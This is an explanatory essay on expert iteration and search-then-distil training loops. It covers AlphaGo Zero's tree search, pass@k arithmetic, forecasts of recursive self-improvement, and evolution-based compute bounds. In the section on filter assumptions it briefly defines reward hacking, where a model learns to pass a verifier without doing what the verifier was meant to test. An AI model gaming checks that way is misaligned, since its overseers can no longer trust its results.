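# Brute-force search followed by learning as a route to more capable AI

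## What search followed by learning is, and the argument for it

Search followed by learning is a way of training an AI system on the best of its own output. The system produces many candidate answers to a problem, a procedure picks out the good ones, and training makes the system more likely to give answers like those without searching. The improved system then searches again. DeepMind used a loop like this to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. AI companies use looser versions to train language models, especially for mathematics and programming.

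Forecasters care about the loop because it may offer a way around the limited supply of good human writing. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. A system that made its own training examples, each somewhat better than its usual work, would need more computing power instead of more human writing. The argument is that with enough computing power, it could become far more capable than the people whose text it started from.

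### The parts of the loop

A *model*, also called a *policy*, is a trained neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes a situation as input and outputs probabilities for the legal moves in Go, or for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model. To produce an answer, the computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. One complete answer to one problem is an *attempt*. Two attempts at the same problem usually differ because the draws are random, and search requires this variety. A *base model* is a language model that has only learned to predict text and has not yet been trained on selected outputs.

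*Brute-force search* means trying very many candidates with little or no guidance about which are promising, as when trying every combination on a lock. In *guided search*, a trained model decides which candidates to try. *Tree search*, the usual method in board games, looks ahead through possible sequences of steps and compares where they lead. Drawing a thousand attempts from a language model is also guided, though it can look like brute force, because the model's probabilities steer it away from gibberish, which makes up nearly all possible strings of characters.

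The next part is the *filter*, which is any procedure for choosing which outputs to keep for training. It can be as simple as a majority vote among attempts. A filter that tests correctness is called a *verifier*. Examples include a program that checks mathematical proofs, a set of tests for a piece of software, and a second model trained as a judge. The last part is *distillation*, which means training a model to directly produce what a slower process, such as a search, has found.

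### One round, and then another

Suppose a developer wants a short program that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest value, ignoring repeats. The developer has two tests. For the list 3, 1, 2 the program should return 2, and for 5, 5, 4 it should return 4. The obvious program sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the sorted list is 4, 5, 5 and the second-to-last item is 5. Removing the repeats before sorting fixes this.

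Say that the model, at the point where the two programs part ways, puts a probability of 4 per cent on removing repeats, that half of the attempts which go that way get the rest right, and that no other route works. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the real arithmetic.) The *success rate*, written p, is the probability that a single attempt is correct. Here p = 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and anyone who asked the model once would probably conclude that it can't do the problem. Now draw k independent attempts instead of one. The probability that at least one of them is correct is called *pass@k*:

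pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a program has a 2 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts is correct is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. On average, two of the hundred are correct. The computer runs all hundred against the tests and keeps those that pass, so nobody has to write a correct program or recognise one.

In the learning step, training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token of the kept programs, including the token at which they left the obvious approach. In practice, developers do this over thousands of problems at once, since a model trained hard on two programs would mostly memorise them. A common variant, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), raises the probability of attempts that pass an automatic check and also lowers the probability of attempts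 that fail. Suppose training raises the 4 per cent to 20 per cent. The success rate is now 0.10, so a single attempt without search succeeds five times as often as before.

In round two, the model doesn't need a hundred attempts at the same problem, because it nearly always finds a solution within the first few dozen. The gain is on harder problems. In one of these, removing repeats might be only the first of several unlikely steps, and the model might get the remaining steps right once in 200 tries.

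| | Round one | Round two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of removing repeats | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Success rate, easier problem | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| pass@100, easier problem | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Success rate, harder problem | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| pass@100, harder problem | 2% | 9.5% |

If both models made a hundred attempts at each of a thousand of the harder problems, the first would solve about 20 and the second about 95. The next round of training uses those 95 solutions, which contain steps that the model rarely took before.

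This example makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the tests catch wrong programs. If the developer had forgotten the list with a repeated 5, the obvious program would have passed, and training would have taught the model the mistake. The share of wrong outputs that a filter accepts is its *false acceptance rate*. A model that learns to score well on a filter without doing what the filter was meant to test is *reward hacking*. The second assumption, in the table's third column, is that a habit learned on easy problems carries over in full to hard ones.

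### Where the idea comes from

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) gave the method its usual name, *expert iteration*, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The name refers to repeated rounds of search and distillation. They started from the idea that problems made up of many decisions in a row, such as games, require both planning and generalisation, and that a different component can supply each. Tree search does the planning. A neural network generalises from the plans, learning to recognise good moves in positions that the search never examined. The newly trained network then guides the next tree search, which produces stronger plans for the network to learn from.

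In expert iteration, the network is called the apprentice and the search built on top of it is called the expert. The title of "Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" alludes to the psychological distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation. Similarly, a chess player who has slowly worked out why a certain sacrifice wins may later see the same idea at a glance, and can then think slowly about what comes after it. How much the apprentice improves in one round depends on how much better the expert plays and how much of that difference the apprentice retains.

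In the classical form, learning from the search changes the model's weights. In a recent variant, the weights stay fixed. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, describe a system that runs a frozen language model through many rounds of search and checking and writes what it learned into files, which the model reads at the start of the next round. They present this as structurally related to expert iteration, and they warn that their verifier can accept a wrong candidate or reject a right one, so only later verified results can establish an improvement. The forecasts described below mostly depend on the classical form, in which the next model is more capable even without reading such files.

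AlphaGo Zero came out of independent work in the same year, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw something more general in it. As Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the program, a network proposes moves, an expensive search uses the network many times over to choose a better move, and training teaches the network to arrive at the better move without the search. As the network improves, so does any search that relies on it, and the network "chases this moving target". Christiano's word for the expensive step is *amplification*. With distillation for the cheap one, a whole run of the loop fits on a line:

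next model = distil(amplify(current model))

That description isn't specific to Go. Christiano suggested that the model could be a question-answering system, and that amplification could mean calling it several times, first to break a question into pieces and then to answer each piece. Or the model could make small changes to a workspace of notes, and amplification would mean letting it think for longer.

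Christiano was interested in safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a numerical score for the system to maximise, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. The loop above needs only a way to improve a model's decisions, and it moves towards a *fixed point*, a model that another round of amplification and distillation would leave unchanged. If the amplifying step preserved good intentions while adding competence, the resulting model might be both capable and safe. The essay is a research proposal, and Christiano conceded that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not be such a step. A commenter on the essay raised a difficulty that matters for capability as much as for safety. A game of Go ends with a winner even when both players move at random, so the search always gets some information from outside the network, whereas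 a model that consults copies of itself about a hard question gets none.

### How forecasters use it

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on forecasting advanced AI, gave the loop a role in the *intelligence explosion*, a feedback process in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he argued that this process has to begin with systems well short of human level, because by the time AI matched people in every respect and ran on tens of millions of chips, the process would already be far along. The early systems must therefore make up for their weaknesses through repetition, which they can do in abundance. His examples include running a weak model thousands of times to do the work of one person, taking a majority vote among its answers, and using more computation to search deeper, as AlphaGo does.

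His most distinctive example is practice material. Schools put skills in order and set exercises at a suitable level, rather than having people open library books at random pages. Self-play gave the successors of AlphaGo something similar automatically, since a program that plays itself always meets an opponent of its own strength. Shulman pointed out that a player who always wins or always loses has trouble finding out which moves were good. The programming example above likewise requires problems that the model solves only some of the time, because it has no successful programs to learn from if it always fails and nothing left to learn if it always succeeds. A language model could set itself programming problems, write tests for them, and try to write programs that pass. The interpreter, the software that runs the programs, would then supply the training signal. No company would pay its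 staff to write a billion such exercises. Shulman also offered evolution as evidence that crude search on a vast scale can produce intelligence at all.

Part of this picture stopped being hypothetical in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, *reasoning models* that write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Scaling inference*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces OpenAI's finding that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to answer. Each tenfold increase in computation added about the same number of points, so for a customer with one question, further improvement soon costs more than it is worth.

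In early 2025, a new version of the argument proposed that the main use of an expensive reasoning model might be to produce training data for its successor. Whenever the model reached a correct answer, the company that owned it could remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the cleaned-up version. Customers might see only a smaller, cheaper descendant. The proposal included the caveat that such training might work only once, producing a sudden jump on benchmarks before progress returned to its old rate. Improvement on tasks far from those used in training would suggest more than a one-time gain.

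The philosopher Toby Ord worked through both possibilities a month later, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. In the modest version, a company uses its reasoning models to write high-quality text, proofs and programs, and adds them to the training data for its next base model. This would let companies keep scaling up models as they do now, but would change little else. Companies want such material. Ord cites court documents saying that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 resorted to LibGen, a pirate library of books, because it could not match GPT-4 without it.

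The ambitious version repeats Christiano's two steps many times. A model such as GPT-4o reasons at length, a second model is trained to give the same final answers without the reasoning, and then the second model reasons at length. Each new model is slightly worse than the amplified system it imitates but better than the model before it. One round might also take much less time than training a new base model. Ord thought this could count as recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reserves that term for gains that strengthen a system's capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. Ord acknowledged that the plan might fail. Improvement could level off early, each distillation could need a much larger network than the last, the steps could be too slow or too many, or the engineering could take years.

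*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, uses the name of Christiano's scheme, *iterated distillation and amplification*, for one of two breakthroughs that a fictional company makes in March 2027. Amplification means letting a model think for longer, running many copies in parallel, giving them tools, and working equally hard to pick out the best results. Distillation is reinforcement learning on those results. According to the scenario, early forms of the method had worked for years, but only on tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding. Its decisive assumption is that by 2027 models can judge less clear-cut things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the loop to run on many other tasks. In the story, a superhuman programmer follows. The forecasters later pushed back their median date for such a programmer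 by a year and a half, but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility.

Opinion has since shifted towards shorter timelines, but forecasters still disagree. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, after thinking earlier that year that it was probably the better part of a decade away. Patel's view changed partly because of AI progress in domains where answers can be checked, and what that progress implied for AI research. Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), between Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the 2027 scenario, and the researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed most about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil put it at around 20 per cent.

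### The argument in six premises

Hardly anyone bases forecasts like these entirely on search and learning. The part of the case that does depend on search and learning requires six things to be true. If only the last were false, the result would be systems like AlphaGo Zero, which are far better than any person at some tasks but can't help with others.

1. Search finds outputs better than the model's usual ones. With a success rate of 0.02 a hundred attempts will usually do. With a success rate of zero no number will, and in between lie problems whose solutions the model could produce in principle but that nobody could afford to wait for.

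2. Training keeps the gain. The new model has to manage in one attempt a good part of what the old one managed only by searching. It has to do so on problems outside its training set, and without getting worse at other things.

3. A filter can tell good outputs from bad. It also has to go on doing so after training has made the model very good at whatever the filter rewards.

4. The gain repeats over many rounds. A single jump from 0.02 to 0.10 is useful but no reason to expect superintelligence. Each new model has to open up problems that were out of reach for the last one, and this has to continue for a long time before the loop arrives at its fixed point.

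5. The compute is affordable. Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a search that throws away 98 attempts in every hundred has paid for all hundred. If each further gain costs many times more than the one before, the loop can stall for lack of money while still working in principle.

6. The loop reaches the tasks that matter. A computer can run a short program against its tests in a second or so. Deciding which research project deserves a year's work is another sort of task, since the verdict may take the whole year to arrive and competent people may still disagree about it.

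## What search can find, with and without a trained guide

Search without a guide fails on problems that people solve every day. Suppose a proof needs 40 steps, and only one of the 30 possible moves at each step leads to the finished proof. There are 30^40 paths, or about 10^59. A machine that had tested a billion billion paths every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10^23 of them.

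Now suppose a trained model chooses the moves and picks the right one with probability q each time. (This simplifies real proofs, where several routes may work and some steps are much harder than others.) An attempt succeeds only if all 40 choices are right, so the success rate is p = q^40. With q = 0.8, the model succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, which a computer could easily run. With q = 0.9, it succeeds about once in 68.

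Going from 0.8 to 0.9 saves so many attempts because the improvement compounds. Each choice becomes 1.125 times as likely to be right, so over 40 steps an attempt becomes about 111 times as likely to succeed. Even a change from 0.800 to 0.808, which a developer might not notice in a test of single moves, cuts the expected number of attempts by a third. The main reason to alternate search with training is that a small gain in the guide greatly reduces the number of attempts the next search needs. The expected number of attempts also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A proof of 80 steps would take the 0.8 model about 57 million attempts and the 0.9 model about 4,600.

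All of this assumes that the search gets no feedback until an attempt ends. If a test could show after each move whether it was the right one, blind search would need at most 30 tries per step, or 1,200 in total. Proof checkers reject illegal moves, but they don't show whether a legal move will lead to a proof. Tree search, which the next section covers, gets much of its strength from estimating partway through an attempt how well it is going.

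### Why scores rise slowly with more attempts

The formula from the previous section, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, holds because k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. To find E, the average number of attempts needed for one success, count the first attempt as one. It fails with probability 1 − p, and then an average of E more are needed. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Planning for only the average number of attempts is a little misleading, because when p is small, 1/p attempts give only a 63 per cent chance of success. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3/p attempts, or about 22,500 for the 40-step proof and the 0.8 model.

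So pass@k on a single problem climbs steeply once k gets close to 1/p. The average over a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, climbs much more slowly if the problems differ widely in difficulty. For example, a benchmark might have five equal-sized groups of problems, with success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which average 2.2 per cent. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has a success rate of 2.2 per cent.

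| Attempts per problem | Mixed difficulty | Equal difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 35% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts brings one more group within reach and adds about 20 points, so the score rises with the logarithm of k. Most of the extra attempts are wasted on problems that the model has already solved or that are still far too hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) proposes avoiding the first kind of waste, where a checker is available, by moving on from each problem as soon as one attempt passes.

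The five groups are only a convenience. *More Bang for the Buck* shows more generally that if the distribution of success rates on a benchmark follows a power law close to zero, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) for large k. A smaller α means more very hard problems. With α = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains measured curves in the same way. The chance of failing every attempt at any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems falls much more slowly because so many problems have tiny success rates.

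### What repeated attempts have found

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured such curves in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, where an attempt passes if the edited code passes the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. DeepSeek's score rose by an average of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts, close to the gain in the invented benchmark above.

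Weak models gained the most in proportion. With 10,000 attempts, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02 per cent of competitive programming problems to solving 7.1 per cent. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27 per cent to 57 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The second gain is probably partly luck, because any attempt with the right final answer counted, however bad the reasoning, and the answers are often small whole numbers. Programs that have to pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

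Brown and colleagues also compared models from the same family. When they plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves had similar slopes but different starting points, so a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a stronger model's attempts to match it. Whether a larger model was a better use of computation depended on the task. With the same total computation, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 solved more word problems and formal proofs than the 70-billion-parameter version, because it could make more attempts. On competitive programming, the larger model nearly always did better.

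Those models are long obsolete, but newer experiments show similar gains. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 51.8 per cent of the easier geometry problems correctly when it gave one answer, always choosing the most likely next token. When it made 16 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct on 89.9 per cent. On a harder set, going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3 to 68.9 per cent, but the accuracy of the answers chosen by a trained selection method barely rose, from 37.9 to 38.0 per cent.

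*ScaleDiag* (2026) reports a similar gap on a different task, finding the right point on a computer screen. Eight attempts raised the share of cases with at least one correct point by 5 to 11 percentage points across four models, but choosing the most central of the eight points recovered almost none of that gain. Search found the better outputs in both experiments, but recognising them requires a filter, which a later section covers.

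Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem, and none of the models solved any. They suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. It matters whether the success rate in such a case is zero or only very small. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the average pass@k levels off below 100 per cent if some fraction of problems has a success rate of exactly zero.

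In principle, a language model gives every string of text some probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce every solution. But developers often cut off the unlikely tokens. The experiments in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) normally allow only the 20 most likely tokens at each point, which rules out any solution that needs the 21st. The paper also cautions that successes nobody has observed may be rare rather than impossible. After 10,000 failed attempts at one problem, the success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

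*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem don't determine pass@k for any k larger than n, even with an unlimited number of problems. Any forecast from a few hundred attempts to a million therefore depends on an assumption about how hard the unsolved problems are.

### Evolution as a proof that crude search works

Shulman gives evolution as an example of crude search on a vast scale. It had no trained guide and no foresight. He told Patel that its success gives "something of an upper bound" on how hard it is to make intelligence.

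A decade earlier, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows only that the problem isn't extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some other route. In the other, engineers could repeat evolution itself by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. Only the second requires an estimate of computing power.

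Evolution can't have been brute force in the same sense as the blind search for a 40-step proof. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each had tried one path through the proof, together they would have covered at most about one path in 10^19. Evolution succeeded with so few attempts because it kept partial successes. An animal with slightly better eyes leaves more offspring, and later mutations build on those eyes. This is much closer to the search that gets a signal after every step, and it works only if there is a route to intelligence on which most steps help creatures reproduce.

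Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation evolution used by counting neurons. They assigned 100,000 to each of the world's 10^19 insects and multiplied the total by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron requires. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16, and a century of progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap.

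The figure that forecasters now quote most often comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and multiplied three rough numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP per animal per second = 10^41 FLOP

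This estimate is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a rate. Over a one-year run, their range is about 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. The two estimates are compatible, mostly because the older one is so wide. For comparison, Cotra put the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game *StarCraft II*, at about 10^23 FLOP.

### Was evolution lucky?

Any species able to ask how intelligence evolved will find that it evolved on its own planet, whether intelligence arose on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. This is an *observer selection effect*, because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. If Earth was one of very few such planets, rerunning its history on a computer would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent, and 10^41 FLOP would not be a bound on the compute needed.

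How damaging this is depends partly on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should take their own existence as evidence for theories on which there are many observers like them. This overwhelmingly favours easy evolution and, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, does so almost regardless of what biologists discover, which some people will find hard to accept. Under the main alternative, the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of some kind. Their own existence is then only weak evidence about how easy evolution is, and they have to rely on the details of Earth's history instead.

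Some of those details are encouraging. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately from humans. The selection effect guarantees only that one line of descent reached human intelligence, so Shulman and Bostrom count these other lines as evidence that much of the route is not extraordinarily difficult. The evidence doesn't cover the start or the end of the route, because all of these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and none of them reached human intelligence.

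The timing of human evolution also suggests how much luck can explain. Suppose that evolution had to complete n very unlikely steps in sequence before the Earth became uninhabitable. The chance of completing them all by time t grows roughly as t^n, so when n is large, the planets where evolution succeeds usually do so very late. Humans arrived with about a fifth of the habitable period left. With seven such steps, about 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have succeeded as early as Earth did, but with a hundred steps, practically none would. Luck may therefore have carried life through a few very unlikely steps, but it can't explain hundreds of small improvements in brains.

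In the conversation with Patel, Shulman answered the rest of the objection by saying that engineers can skip some of the barriers. If the lucky accident was the first cell or the first brain, people who already have computers don't need to repeat it. This is a good reply for cells, but for brains it assumes that artificial neurons do whatever matters in real ones. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite an estimate that accounting for luck could raise the compute figure by up to a factor of a million, or not at all if the relevant abilities are recent.

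### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only brains. But natural selection also needed a world in which some brains did better than others, with food, weather, predators and bodies. Anyone repeating evolution on a computer would have to use more compute to simulate that world. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of this extra compute and added their own.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
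| --- | --- |
| All animal brains, from Cotra | 10^41 |
| One copy of the video game *Minecraft*, running for a billion years | 5 × 10^27 |
| A model of the Earth's atmosphere, running for a billion years | 4 × 10^29 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |
| The Earth's energy budget, at rates adjusted from the physical limit of computation | 10^45 |
| The same budget, at the human body's efficiency, from Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10^40 |

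The two small figures don't answer the objection, even though adding either to 10^41 changes nothing, because a single copy of *Minecraft* could hardly hold 10^21 worms. If each worm needed as much computation for its surroundings as the game uses, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and simulating the world would take tens of millions of times more computation than simulating the brains. The two energy-based figures don't answer it either, because they limit how much computing could have happened on Earth, and simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself.

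Shulman and Bostrom anticipated the objection and thought that its extreme form was unlikely to be right. They argued that there is no reason why the best place to evolve intelligence should resemble nature, and that an artificial world that took little compute to simulate and rewarded abstract reasoning might do better. This is plausible, and AI systems have learned a great deal in worlds as simple as a Go board. But the reply gives up part of the evolutionary argument's appeal, which was that it relied on something that had actually happened. Ahuja and Schmidt observe that an estimate for a simpler world depends on speculation about what evolution might have needed.

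### How a forecaster can use the bound

Even taken loosely, the bound makes it hard to argue that no amount of computation could produce intelligence, and it suggests a rough upper limit on the amount needed. Cotra put the chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the evolutionary estimate at about 10 per cent. A figure of 25 per cent seemed defensible to Cotra, but 50 per cent did not, partly because AI systems had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution spent on such abilities. All of AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution used in one second.

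Another reason is that evolution was inefficient in ways that engineers can avoid. Much of its selection acted on immune systems and muscles. As Shulman told Patel, it also produced the same fatal mutations repeatedly and passed only a little DNA from each generation to the next, losing what the animals had learned. Training a neural network keeps what the network has learned and calculates which way to change each weight. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether efficiency gains like these amount to 5 orders of magnitude or 25. They doubted that the gains could make a rerun of evolution feasible, and concluded that the argument has to rely mostly on its other version, in which engineers find a different route.

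The bound can't show that any particular method will work, including a language model that learns from its own best answers. In the 40-step proof, a guide that is right 80 per cent of the time cuts blind search by about 55 orders of magnitude, more than any of these estimates would require. But the example assumes that such a guide exists. Evolution is no evidence that a model trained on human proofs will choose good steps in proofs beyond any that people have written.

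The bound also doesn't show how far below it the real requirement lies. Shulman spread the probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude up to the bound. If the range runs from 10^25 to 10^41 FLOP, each tenfold increase in training computation gets about 6 per cent of the probability. Raising the top to 10^47, to allow for luck, reduces that to 4.5 per cent, and including every atom reduces it to about 3 per cent. Even very large errors in the bound therefore make only a modest difference to the forecast. The assumption of an even spread matters more, and nothing in the history of animal evolution shows that the requirement is as likely to be near 10^30 FLOP as near 10^40.

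## Board games, where search improves every move

In the previous section's 40-step proof, the guide already picked the right step 80 per cent of the time. Board-game programs have built their own guides from nothing by playing against themselves and learning from the games.

An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The program tried each legal move and chose the one that led to the highest estimate. Training shifted the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one, because positions nearer the end of a game are easier to judge. If the network gave 60 per cent before a move and 70 per cent after it, training would raise the 60 a little. The last estimate moved towards the actual result. This method, called *temporal-difference learning*,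 took TD-Gammon from random play to the level of human masters.

Similar methods did much worse in Go, reaching only a weak amateur level, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero. While TD-Gammon looked only a move or two ahead, AlphaGo Zero ran a much deeper search for every move of every training game and learned from what the search found.

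### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, estimates in an interview with Patel that there are roughly 361^300, or about 10^767, possible lines of play, so blind search is even more hopeless than in the 40-step proof.

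AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and gives two outputs. The policy output, p, is a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points and passing). The value output, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. A value of +1 means a certain win, and 0.5 means a 75 per cent chance of winning.

*Monte Carlo tree search* runs this network many times to choose one move. It builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. For each move in the tree, it stores P, the network's probability for the move; N, the number of times the search has visited the move; and Q, the average value of the positions reached through it. The program makes 1,600 passes through the first three stages below, then carries out the fourth.

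1. Selection. The program follows the tree down from the current position, at each point taking the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet.

2. Expansion and evaluation. It runs the network once on that position. The policy output supplies P for each move from there, and the value output estimates who is winning. If the game is already over, the rules supply the result instead.

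3. Backup. It returns along the same path, adds one to each N, and averages the new value into each Q, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

4. Play. It chooses a real move according to how often the search visited each option.

The score in the selection stage is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

where c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up. The search therefore starts with the network's favourites and drifts towards whatever turns out well.

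Suppose that a position has three serious moves, that c is 1, and that each move's average value stays the same throughout the search. With these invented numbers, 1,600 simulations divide up as follows:

| Move | Network's probability (P) | Average value (Q) | Visits (N) | Share of visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 58 | 3.6% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1,537 | 96.1% |
| C | 0.10 | −0.2 | 5 | 0.3% |

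The network preferred A, but B leads to better positions. By the end of the search, A's bonus is 0.6 × 40 / 59, or 0.41, and B's is 0.01, so both moves score about 0.51. The scores stay level only if the search gives nearly all its visits to B.

The search usually picks better moves than the network alone because it checks each move against strong replies and evaluates positions closer to the end of the game. Some branches reach the end, where the result is exact. When training starts, the weights are random, so the results of finished games are the only real information available. The network learns to evaluate positions near the end of the game first, then earlier ones.

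### A better label for every position

After each game, AlphaGo Zero has two targets for every position in it. The target for the policy output is π, the probabilities that the search recommended:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all moves b)

The *temperature*, τ, controls how strongly these probabilities favour the most visited move. For the first 30 moves of a training game it is 1, so each move's probability is its share of the visits and the games vary. After that it is close to zero, and the program plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into P at the current position, so that the search occasionally tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

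The target for the value output is z, the result of the game, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The first term is smallest, on average, when v equals the average result from positions like this one. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example above, it's 1.18 before training and would fall to 0.18 if the network learned to copy the search perfectly. The third, in which λ is a small constant, discourages large weights and so helps prevent the network from memorising particular games.

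AlphaGo Zero learns from both players in every game, including the loser, whereas the model in the programming example from the first section learned only from attempts that passed. If the network rated move A highest for the losing player but the search chose B, that correction is useful even though the player lost. The search takes about 1,600 runs of the network to find a better answer for each position, and the next network learns to approximate that answer in one run.

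The introduction to *Eric Jang* contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning on language models, where a correct final answer doesn't show which of perhaps 100,000 tokens were responsible for it. A search that improves every move largely avoids this *credit assignment* problem.

AlphaGo Zero's one test applied to networks rather than games. A new network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best network so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero, the more general program that followed, dropped this test and always used the latest network.

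### What self-play achieved

The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. The program generated games in batches of 25,000, so the run amounted to nearly 200 rounds of search and learning. Silver and colleagues found that the program improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led them to expect. This is good evidence for premise 4, that the gain can repeat, at least within a game.

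After three hours of training, the program played like a beginner who grabs stones greedily. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had started from human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. The researchers then held a tournament at five seconds per move and measured strength in *Elo* points, a scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games.

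| Player | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did use search, so training had kept much of what earlier searches found. But search still added 2,130 points to its rating. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

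That gap is also what makes another round of training possible. Without it, the loop would have reached its fixed point.

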